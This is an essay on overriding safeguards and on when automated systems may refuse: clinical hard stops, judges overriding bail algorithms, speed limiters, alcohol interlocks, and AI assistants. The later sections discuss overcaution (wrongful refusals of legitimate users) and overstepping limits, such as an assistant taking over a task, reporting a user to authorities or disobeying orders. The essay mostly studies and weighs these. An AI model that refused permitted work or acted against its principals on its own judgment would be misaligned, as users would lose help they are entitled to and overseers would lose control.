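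Clinicians may also work around a hard stop, for example by entering an order another way. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a notice on medication safety, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce this risk. Workarounds weaken the model's assumption that a hard limit stops every attempt, and they may leave no record that the operator bypassed the safeguard.

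### Judges, parole officers and hiring managers

Courts offer a purer test of an unrestricted right to override. Many American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a computer's recommendation, along with its estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. They can ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures what happens when judges do so in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region.

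A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct whether or not the judge predicts it well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70 percent it rated safest. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants released by more lenient judges, relying on the fact that the court assigned cases nearly at random.

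Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. The groups were similar in age, politics and experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore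 struggle to decide in advance who should have an override right, and would have to look at each judge's record.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose risk scores were close to the thresholds between levels of supervision. Parole officers departed from the level an algorithm recommended in about a quarter of cases. Supervising people more closely than recommended reduced new arrests over three years, while supervising them less closely had no significant effect. The study used the random assignment of officers to separate the effect of overrides from differences between parolees.

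The first result might only show that closer supervision works for anyone near a threshold, no matter who chooses the parolee. The second is better evidence of officers' judgment, since they may have picked people who could manage with less supervision, which would save effort without increasing crime. But finding no significant increase in arrests does not prove that there was none.

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat, where most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also mention a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

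### When an override right helps

An operator's better information raises $p$ only if it concerns the decision at hand. Knowing about a defendant's addiction helps a judge in a way that remembering an unrelated violent crime from last week does not. Designers can sometimes add the missing information to the safeguard instead. If the prescribing software had a record of which patients had a condition that warranted both drugs, those doctors would not need to override it.

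A safeguard's reliability has to be judged against how often people are tempted to override it wrongly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a speed limiter has the wrong limit on one trip in 50 and the driver tries to override it every time that happens. If the driver also wants to speed on every second trip, only about 4 percent of the override attempts are justified. If the driver wants to speed on only one trip in 100, 67 percent are. With the harms assumed earlier, the limiter should let the second driver override it freely but impose a hard limit on the first.

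Operators need enough time to notice a mistake and correct it. When they have only seconds, it is safer to settle exceptions beforehand, as New York did when it exempted emergency vehicles from its limiters. A doctor usually has time to phone a pharmacist, and a hard stop that a second person can lift in a few minutes does much less harm when it is wrong than one that nobody can lift.

Whether harm is reversible can count for or against an override right. An unnecessary laboratory test costs little, so the case for preventing doctors from ordering one is weak. The case for a hard limit is stronger when the harm from being blocked is reversible but the harm from overriding is not. A short delay in starting an antibiotic can be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another, so a hospital cannot decide whether to allow overrides by looking at the drug alone.

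Asking operators to record a reason for an override should deter those who have none, but there is little evidence that it does. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that requiring doctors to justify overriding severe alerts has been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies. It also describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than ten. Operators who must give reasons all day may likewise start typing them automatically.

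Scrutinizing people's decisions without reviewing their reasons may change those decisions without improving them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their previous behavior soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

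A log of reasons can still help a safeguard's maintainers, because they can use it to estimate $p$ for each rule. In Poly and colleagues' review, doctors most often wrote that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and a hospital can check both against its records. Poly and colleagues suggest first revising the alerts for allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs outside the hospital's approved list, since reviewers judged a large proportion of those overrides appropriate.

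## Is it legitimate to make breaking the law physically impossible?

A hard limit can save more lives than a soft one and still be the wrong way to enforce a law. States usually enforce speed limits by punishing people who break them. A driver can drive at 70 km/h where the limit is 50, and if the police notice, the driver can pay the fine or contest it in court. A hard speed limiter prevents the offence, so nobody has to detect, prosecute or judge it.

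Technology can also make punishment more certain without preventing the offence. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, gives the example of cameras that photograph cars running red lights. A driver can still cross the line to let an ambulance through and explain this to a judge afterwards. A car that always stopped at red lights would not let the driver do this.

### What prevention takes away

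A driver held to 50 by a speed limiter has not chosen to obey the law. Some people value that choice for its own sake, but it counts for less when somebody else may die because of it. Stanford CIS (2010), a commentary from an internet-law centre at Stanford, discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's question of whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could. Hardly anyone would decline, so the loss of choice cannot be a decisive objection by itself.

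The loss of a court hearing is more serious. Police officers can let a driver off with a warning, prosecutors can drop a case and judges can acquit. The Stanford commentary points out that if the offence cannot occur, the executive has nothing to prosecute and the courts have nothing to review. The programmers' reading of the law then becomes final, even where it is mistaken. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther warns that if governments use AI to perfect both the law and people's compliance with it, the legal regulation of AI will itself depend on AI.

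Prevention also removes the pressure that disobedience puts on bad laws. In the commentary's examples, Rosa Parks never reaches the front of the segregated bus, and Henry David Thoreau cannot refuse to pay his tax because it is taken from his wages. Ordinary lawbreaking can also put pressure on laws. Congress imposed a national 55 mph limit in 1974 to save fuel, and huge numbers of drivers ignored it. Congress relaxed the limit in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. If cars had been unable to exceed 55 mph, legislators would have had less evidence that the limit was failing. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that perfect enforcement impedes the development of legal systems.

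But strict enforcement can also hasten a law's repeal, as President Ulysses Grant argued in his first inaugural address. A speed limiter set to 55 mph would have annoyed nearly every driver, and most drivers can vote. Rosa Parks lived in Alabama when officials kept most Black citizens from voting, so disobedience was one of her few means of protest. The argument for leaving people able to disobey is therefore strongest for laws that burden people with little political power, and fairly weak for speed limits.

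### The case for prevention

The moral case for compulsory speed limiters rests on harm to other people. Drivers often speed, which puts others at a risk serious enough to justify making speeding an offence. If preventing that harm justifies punishing drivers, it seems to justify a device that stops them from causing it. Limiters may create some new risks for the drivers themselves, but drivers should accept these to reduce the danger to everyone else.

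*Need for speed?*, a philosophy article, argues that nearly all vehicles should be required to have limiters that make speeding impossible. It starts from the general principle that the state should prohibit a product design if regulating it would greatly reduce the harm that users do to others by using the product illegally, provided that certain further conditions hold. Some such conditions are clearly necessary, because a phone that blocked every threatening message would also reduce harm but would probably block jokes and song lyrics too.

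Alcohol interlocks are meant to prevent drink driving by stopping a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, consider fitting one to every car, as several Swedish political parties had proposed. They argue that the usual remedies have fallen short. Extensive policing is expensive and arguably intrusive, and severe punishment may be out of proportion to the risk of most single trips.

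American drunk-driving figures support the point about punishment. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts deaths in crashes involving a driver over the 0.08 alcohol limit at 12,429 in 2023. It also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. That is roughly one death for every 10,000 drunk trips. A penalty based on the total harm would be very harsh for any one driver, but one based on the risk of a single trip might deter few people. An interlock avoids this dilemma because it doesn't punish anyone.

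Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist also reject the objection that interlocks take responsibility away from drivers. People who know that their car will not start after four drinks still have to arrange another way home.

### Is prevention paternalistic?

Restricting someone is paternalistic if the justification is that person's own good. Compulsory speed limiters also protect drivers, but the argument for them would be just as strong if they didn't, so they are not paternalistic.

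The paternalism objection has slightly more force against alcohol interlocks, because drunk drivers often kill only themselves. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist think that its force is still limited, and that it may disappear for anyone who accepts paternalism when it increases people's overall liberty. A driver whom an interlock prevents from driving home one night keeps the freedom that a prison sentence or serious injury would take away.

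People who never drink and drive have a better complaint, that it is unfair to make them take a breath test before every journey because of what others do. A cheap, quick device would largely answer that complaint, but it would not satisfy a sober driver whose car wrongly failed to start.

### A right to break the law?

Some legal scholars have asked whether people have a right to break the law. Such a right could forbid the state to make violations impossible while still allowing it to punish them. The idea has drawn interest partly because older constitutional objections to automatic enforcement seem weaker as AI becomes more capable.

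Thomas (2024) sketches reasons to think that the state has a duty not to enforce its own law fully, even leaving aside limited budgets and obviously unjust laws. The proposed duty is defeasible, meaning that strong enough reasons can outweigh it. Preventing thousands of deaths a year is surely a strong enough reason, but stopping people from parking for ten minutes too long probably isn't.

### The driver on the way to hospital

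A hard limiter enforces the posted speed limit, which is only part of the law. Many legal systems also recognise a defence of necessity. The Model Penal Code, a template on which many American states have drawn, treats an otherwise criminal act as justified if the person believes it necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law aims to prevent, unless the legislature has plainly excluded the defence. Where a defence like this applies to speeding, a driver who does 70 in a 50 zone to get an unconscious passenger to hospital may be acting lawfully, and a car that held the driver to 50 would then be preventing a lawful act.

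English courts have applied a related defence to drunk drivers. In *DPP v Bell* (1992), a man who was over the alcohol limit drove away from people who he feared would seriously hurt him. The defence succeeded because he drove no further than he needed to. In *DPP v Jones* (1990), the defence failed because a man fleeing an attacker drove all the way home without checking whether anyone was still following. The courts could distinguish these cases because they heard the evidence afterwards, whereas an interlock would have stopped both men from driving away.

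Such emergencies are rare, and calling an ambulance is often the better choice. Their rarity reduces the total harm a hard limit does, but not the harm to a person who has such an emergency.

### Overrides, logs and limits for offenders

An emergency override is the most direct answer to the necessity objection. Drivers could declare an emergency for a whole journey, with a log and a penalty for lying. This would restore much of what a speed limiter takes away, because drivers could choose to speed and a court could judge whether they were right.

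The log creates a privacy problem, and EU rules largely stop speed limiters from keeping one. In the United States, Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the main group campaigning for detection technology in cars, rejects any device that gives the police access to information, according to its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026). One compromise would be to keep the log inside the car and release it only if a prosecuted driver relies on the emergency as a defence or a court orders it.

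It is harder to let drunk drivers declare their own emergencies, because alcohol impairs the judgment this requires. The device could instead permit a few hundred metres at low speed, which would have let the driver in *Bell* get away but would not have got the driver in *Jones* home.

Governments can also limit prevention to people whom a court has already convicted, as some of the schemes for repeat speeders do. Convicted drivers have had a hearing and can appeal, and the state does not restrict millions of people who have done nothing wrong. NHTSA describes interlocks as proven to prevent drunk driving among drivers with earlier convictions. The *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026), from the American motoring organisation AAA, lists interlocks for all offenders among ten of the most effective measures available.

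Even interlock requirements for convicted drunk drivers meet resistance. In August 2026, California legislators amended a bill that would have required an interlock for everyone convicted of drunk driving. The change spared thousands of first-time offenders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California DUI Bill Weakens Ignition Interlock Requirement* (2026). The bill had wide support in the state capital before then, according to Hepler and Lewis's *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'* (2026). An interlock required only after a conviction also cannot prevent a first offence or stop people who drink and drive without getting caught.

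### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The United States has once before required every new car to have a device meant to stop people driving without a seat belt. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of seat-belt technology, describes the device, which NHTSA required from 15 August 1973, starting with the 1974 model year. The car would start only if the driver was in the seat and had either latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. A warning sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

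NHTSA chose this design because drivers had found ways around the earlier reminder systems. Some left the belt permanently fastened and tucked it behind the seat, while others tied a knot in it to keep it pulled out. The agency expected the interlock to prevent both.

Drivers hated the interlock. By one account, Congress received more letters complaining about it than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974, a little over 14 months after the requirement took effect, Congress abolished it in a wider road-safety act. Ford (1974) noted that more than 56,000 people had died on American highways the year before, in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*.

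The backlash also led Congress to restrict a milder alternative to the interlock, the continuous buzzer. According to the older text of the statute on GovInfo, the government's archive of official documents, a safety standard was barred from requiring or even allowing carmakers to comply by using an interlock, or a seat-belt buzzer that sounded outside the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress removed the limits on buzzers in 2012. Under Title 49, §30124 of the U.S. Code, NHTSA still may not require an interlock, but the current wording no longer stops carmakers from choosing one to meet a standard.

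The charge of paternalism was much stronger against the seat belt interlock than it is against speed limiters, because a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it. The interlock also made every driver buckle up before starting the car on every trip, including those who would have done so a few seconds later. But drivers complained and Congress soon ended the requirement, which counts against the fear that people can never get rid of a law they cannot break.

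### Cars that detect drunk drivers

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The technology may measure the driver's blood alcohol, monitor the driver's performance, or both. It must work passively, without any action by the driver, unlike an interlock, which requires a breath sample. Supporters call the law the HALT Act, and many critics call the technology a "kill switch".

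NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule, although the law allows up to three more years. Its February 2026 report to Congress gives no date for the rule. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Most driver-monitoring cameras are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness instead. The agency is still developing the tests that a standard would need, and has built a prototype that simulates a drunk person's breath.

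Accuracy is the main obstacle. NHTSA warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. By its own figures, the total would be higher, at 227 million, which is 0.1 percent of the estimated 227 billion car trips Americans make each year. A sober person who makes a thousand trips a year, fewer than three a day, would on average be wrongly prevented from making one of them.

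With 127 million impaired trips a year and a 0.1 percent error rate for sober and drunk drivers alike, the cars would correctly stop almost all of those trips but would also stop 227 million sober ones, so nearly two in three interventions would be mistakes. For nine in ten to be correct, the device could misjudge only about one sober trip in 16,000. This estimate is crude, since errors would probably cluster among drivers just under the limit, and someone who had drunk nothing might hardly ever be stopped. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere near even 99.9 percent accuracy.

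What the car should do after it detects impairment is also unsettled. If the trip hasn't started, it can stay parked. If it is already on the road, stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

Congress is divided over whether to keep requiring technology in new vehicles that prevents drunk driving. In January 2026 (Dallas Express, *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*), the House voted 268 to 164 to keep the funding (CBT News, *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*). Opponents of the technology objected that it threatened privacy and due process. In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing the requirement. In June, MADD (2026) reported that the House Appropriations Committee had voted to deny funding for the rule and let the government only study the technology. MADD cites an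 estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in effect. That is more than four-fifths of the drunk-driving deaths that NHTSA counted in 2023, so the estimate depends on the technology working in nearly every car.

A committee vote does not repeal a law, and the mandate has no effect on cars until NHTSA writes a rule. In July, Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* tried to correct social media rumours that the devices were about to arrive. NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate.

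### Tests that both sides could accept

People who disagree about perfect enforcement might still agree on when prevention is acceptable. Using traffic law as a case study, Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) propose principles for "ideal" enforcement, as distinct from the large increase in enforcement that automation makes possible. Five tests for acceptable prevention follow from the arguments above.

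A law should be made physically impossible to break only if breaking it threatens serious harm to other people. Speeding in towns and drunk driving easily meet this test, while driving without a seat belt mostly does not. Petty offences also fail it, even when they would be easy to prevent.

The device should also be accurate, as measured by the share of blocked people who were really breaking the law. A device that is right 99.9 percent of the time can still be wrong in most of its interventions if hardly anyone breaks the rule. By this measure, passive alcohol detection is not ready for every car, though the same sensor might be good enough for drivers with several convictions, who are more likely to be drunk.

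A legislature should vote specifically on whether to make breaking a law physically impossible, because people who accept a rule may still reject a machine that enforces it, as American drivers rejected the seat belt interlock in 1974. A majority vote is not enough protection when the law burdens a minority, as the bus segregation laws did. A court should be able to review such a law before any machine makes it impossible to break.

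An exception for emergencies should cover roughly what the law of necessity covers. This requirement is the hardest for a strict limiter to meet, because a driver who can lift the limit in an emergency can also lift it when there is none. Defenders of a limit with no override have to argue that the lives it saves justify occasionally blocking a lawful act, and that people in an emergency can get help another way.

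Finally, people need a quick way to appeal. A court hearing next month would not help a sober nurse whose car will not start before a night shift. She needs a second breath test within minutes, perhaps on a more accurate device, and someone to call if that fails too. A driver whose car has the wrong speed limit needs a way to report the error and an authority with a duty to correct it.

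## When may a system refuse an instruction?

A speed limiter stops a driver from exceeding a set speed. Software that carries out tasks on request can respond more mildly by declining the task. If a bookkeeping program won't change the date on an invoice, the person who asked can still open the file and type the date. A refusal usually restricts people less than a hard limit does, so it is easier to justify.

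### From asking to reporting

Suppose a manager asks an AI bookkeeping assistant in January to date an invoice 20 December. The manager may be committing fraud by pushing a sale into last year's accounts, or may be replacing a lost invoice that carried that date. Besides complying, the assistant has five options.

| Response | What the assistant does | What it costs an honest manager |
|---|---|---|
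| Confirm | Asks whether the sale took place in December | A few seconds |
| Refuse | Leaves the invoice undone and explains why | The time to write it by hand |
| Escalate | Sends the request to the finance director for approval | A delay and a colleague's suspicion |
| Take over | Dates the invoice in January and locks it | Wrong accounts that the manager can't correct |
| Report | Tells the tax authority | An investigation |

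An assistant that asks for confirmation leaves the decision with the manager, while one that refuses withdraws its help. If it escalates, it also tells someone else about the request and lets that person decide, as when a pharmacist phones a doctor about a risky prescription. If it takes over, it acts against the manager's wishes. If it reports the manager, it exposes them to punishment and can't undo that by apologising.

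The assistant therefore needs to be more certain before it takes each further step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every response would prevent 100 units of harm if the manager is dishonest, and that the five would cost an honest manager 1, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 units. If $q$ is the probability of dishonesty and $c$ the cost to an honest manager, a response does more good than harm when

$$q > \frac{c}{100 + c}$$

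The assistant should then ask once it estimates a 1 percent chance of dishonesty, refuse at 9 percent, escalate at 23 percent and take over at 50 percent, but report only above 91 percent. A stronger step must also achieve something that a milder one would not. If refusing is enough to prevent the fraud, locking the invoice has drawbacks but no added benefit.

The order can change with the circumstances. A note to a fleet manager imposes less on a driver than a car that takes over the steering. Refusing can also be dangerous when doing nothing is, as it was for the four patients in the Philadelphia trial who did not get a drug when they needed it.

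### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed the conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command:

1. Knowledge: it knows how to carry out the command.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to.
3. Priority and timing: it can do so now, given its other tasks.
4. Social role: its role obliges it to do this for this person.
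5. Permissibility: the action would not violate a norm.

Few people would object to a robot refusing on the first three grounds. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong without the other two. A robot that doesn't consider its role follows any stranger who asks it to, or leaves its post in a care home's common room because one resident asks for help in another room. A robot that doesn't consider what is permissible tears a plank off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank.

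Briggs and Scheutz programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to apply the conditions. Their rule for role and permissibility is

$$\text{obl}(\alpha, \varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha, \neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha, \varphi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the robot and $\varphi$ the action. The robot adopts the action as a goal if it has an obligation to do it and nothing permits it not to. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for tasks that only an administrator may order. If an action might harm anyone, including the robot, the robot may decline it.

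In one demonstration, a person tells a robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot can walk, the person is its supervisor, and nothing in its memory marks the step as dangerous, so it adopts the goal. Before it moves, its sonar detects the drop, and it refuses because there is "no support ahead". The person repeats the command. The missing support is now in the robot's memory, so the command fails the permissibility check and the robot answers that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot records this as an exception to its safety rule and walks the next time the person gives the command.

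This is a soft limit, which a person can override by giving a reason rather than by pushing harder. A car could similarly let a driver exceed the speed limit after declaring a medical emergency, but neither machine can check whether the person is telling the truth. The Nao risked only itself by acting on the promise, whereas a car that acted on a lie would put pedestrians at risk.

The safety rule is also too broad for most machines. Almost any car journey might harm someone, so a car with this rule could refuse almost any trip. A usable version would need a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm must be. Briggs and Scheutz presented their work only as a proof of concept and wrote the robot's explanations for each kind of failure by hand.

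### How people react when a robot says no

Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured cans, including a red one it had just built. It knocked down the others without complaint but protested when people chose the red one, and showed distress if they insisted. After three repeated requests it gave in. Nearly everyone who met the protest while other towers were still standing turned to those first. Those who later went back to the red tower usually ordered the robot to knock it down again, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing. The effect persisted when the robot had not built the tower itself, when it did not look human, and when it communicated by text.

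These results are weak evidence about refusals that leave people worse off. Nobody lost much by leaving a tower standing, but an impatient driver whose car refused an instruction would arrive later. The robots' distress may also have influenced people more than their objection did. A hidden experimenter controlled the robots, so the study tested how people respond to a protest, not whether a robot can tell when to protest.

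The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge it. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 Americans videos of a robot teaching two people the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot either pointedly asked whether the person should be making the request or rebuked them, calling the request wrong. Viewers thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint request, and there was weaker evidence that they thought the question was too mild for the wallet request. Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made the robot less likeable, so a robot that is unsure how bad a request is should probably choose the milder reply.

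A mild reply can still do harm if it leaves open whether the robot will comply. Earlier work by two members of the team suggests that asking for clarification about an improper request, instead of rejecting it, can badly influence the person who made it and bystanders. The bookkeeping assistant should therefore ask about the December date, which may be innocent, but should not ask which of two forged signatures the manager prefers.

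### Guide dogs and disobedience that helps

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey their handlers when obeying would be dangerous, which is called intelligent disobedience. If the handler says "forward" as a car approaches, the dog stays at the kerb. The dog has information the handler lacks, and its refusal serves the handler's aim of crossing safely. The refusal is also mild, because standing still is usually safe and the handler can work out what is wrong and give the command again.

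Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues for giving AI teammates a guide dog's ability to disobey, because most cooperative systems follow instructions rigidly even when doing so is counterproductive or unsafe. Mirsky proposes a scale of AI agency, shows how disobedience takes different forms at different levels, and suggests initial boundaries for studying it. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the idea as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, as a dog does to its handler's command.

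The same reasoning can go badly wrong when a machine only thinks it knows better. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this with a mathematical model in which a robot and a person want the same thing, but only the person knows what that is. The person gives orders and sometimes makes mistakes. The chance of ordering action $a$ is

$$P(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

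where $Q(a)$ is how good the action really is for the person and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person is. One robot obeys every order. Another uses past orders to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever is best according to that estimate.

Suppose a commuter's car can take the motorway or a back road, and the commuter values the motorway 2 units more. With $\beta = 2$, the value used in most of the paper's simulations, the commuter orders the motorway 73 percent of the time and mistakenly orders the back road the other 27 percent. The car starts with even odds on which road the commuter prefers. After eight orders for the motorway and two for the back road, the odds that the commuter prefers the motorway are about 400 to 1. If the eleventh order is for the back road, the odds fall only to about 150 to 1, so the car takes the motorway. Once the car has learned the preference,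 it gives the commuter an average of 0.54 units more per morning than a car that always obeys would.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that obeying every order is best only if the person never makes mistakes. When the person is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what the person wants because each order is weaker evidence.

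These results assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose instead that the commuter made no mistakes and chose the back road on two mornings in ten to drop a child at school. The car's model doesn't include the child, so the car treats those orders as mistakes and takes the motorway. If the back road is worth 2 units more on school mornings, the car does 0.4 units a morning worse on average than one that always obeys. In simulations, Milli and colleagues likewise found that robots whose models lacked some of the things people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

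Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. This check would not help the commuter, because a liking for back roads would explain each school-run order on its own. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

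The disobedient car in this model takes over as well as refusing, because it drives somewhere the commuter did not ask to go. If it asked "Not the motorway today?" instead, it would keep most of the benefit and avoid the mistake on school mornings. The model also covers only one person's interests. A car that perfectly understood an impatient driver would drive at 70, so refusing for the sake of a pedestrian or the law needs a different argument.

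### Should AI agents refuse to break the law?

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI in 2025. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyses their proposal, they argue that advanced AI agents should have a general duty to comply with the law. They also argue that designers should make these agents refuse illegal actions even when the actions would benefit the people the agents work for.

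The argument for letting a system refuse illegal instructions rests on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An accountant who forges an invoice on a manager's orders is still liable for the forgery. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law developed on the assumption that agents keep their own duty to obey the law, and that this duty stops employers from profiting while other people bear the harm. Software has no such duty and no fear of prison, so a company that replaces the accountant with software that does whatever the manager says removes a person who might have refused.

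One objection to a duty to refuse is that the law is often unclear. The 52 programmers who wrote speeding-ticket software could not agree on how to apply a speed limit, and a bookkeeping assistant would face far vaguer rules. Human accountants manage such rules by asking questions, consulting lawyers and refusing only what is plainly illegal, and software can do the same. A duty to refuse only clear and serious breaches would avoid most of the difficulty, but it would let doubtful cases through.

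Another difficulty is that countries' laws differ. Thailand imprisons people for insulting its king, while most countries would not punish a joke that did so. An assistant that obeyed every country's laws could not help anyone write such a joke. If it applied only the law of the place where the user is, it would censor Thai writers on behalf of the Thai state. Requiring refusal only for acts that nearly every country treats as serious crimes, such as murder and fraud, would protect those writers, but it would leave out many good local laws.

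The Thai case also shows why critics worry about bad laws. Some human clerks will always quietly decline to apply an unjust rule, but identical copies of a law-following program would all apply it. The same uniformity helps when the government breaks the law, because officials who want to make illegal arrests could not find a more compliant copy. Supporters can also point out that refusing to help break a law is much weaker than enforcing it. The software need not report the writer, who can still write the joke by hand. This reply loses force as people depend on software for more of their work, because a company that has replaced its whole accounts department has nobody left to do that work by hand.

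Existing law may also be the wrong standard for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get around market manipulation rules that legislators wrote with humans in mind. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. In the invoice case, the intent that matters is the manager's, so the assistant can at least ask about it. But when an agent chooses its own method of reaching a goal, there may be no human intent to ask about. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), which asks why AI agents should obey the law at all, cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that a properly working machine embodies law as well as obeying it. If so, users would be subject to the version of the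 law that the designers built in.

### What Microsoft's rules require

Some companies now publish rules for when their models should refuse. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. As Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes it, the draft contains red lines that users can't override, including bans on assisting cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The code ranks above users' preferences, and text that a model reads on a web page must not change its core rules. Models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. (Whether the law gives anyone a right to stop a system is a separate matter.)

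THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. For example, an assistant without permission to open last year's accounts should say that it could not finish the job instead of using the finance director's password.

Under the draft, models must also stay within the bounds people set and not expand their goals, which leaves little room for a model to take over or report anyone on its own initiative. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

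### The cost of refusing the wrong people

Firm red lines also block some legitimate users. According to Gibson, the ban on helping with cyberattacks covers exploit code (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). A security team may need such code to test its own company's systems, but the ban, taken literally, would block that team as well as criminals. Whether a supplier may be stricter than the law in this way is a question about its power over customers.

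As with alcohol detectors in cars, even an accurate system will refuse many honest people if few requests are unlawful. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 are unlawful, and an assistant refuses all of them along with 1 percent of the rest. It then wrongly refuses about 100 people, ten for every offender. Under the invented figures above, a wrongful refusal does 10 units of harm and a rightful one prevents 100, so the assistant does almost exactly as much harm as it prevents. If it instead asked a question in each of those 110 cases, honest users would lose only a few seconds, though some offenders would lie.

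A company that measures only how often its assistant refuses harmful requests will miss the cases where it wrongly refuses legitimate ones. The Philadelphia trial had a similar flaw, because it counted abandoned orders as successes even when the patient needed the drug. Companies could instead have reviewers judge a sample of refusals, as researchers have done with overridden prescribing alerts.

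## What override and stop rights does the EU AI Act give human overseers?

The EU's AI Act legally requires that people be able to monitor AI systems it classifies as high-risk while they work, set aside their output and stop them. These duties fall on the companies that make and use the systems, and start in December 2027 at the earliest. Microsoft's draft code similarly forbids its models to resist an authorised person who shuts them down, but Microsoft can rewrite its own code.

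An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include education, hiring, asylum and criminal proceedings. AI that works as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

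### Who must do what

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The employer assigns human oversight to a recruiter, who checks the rankings. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

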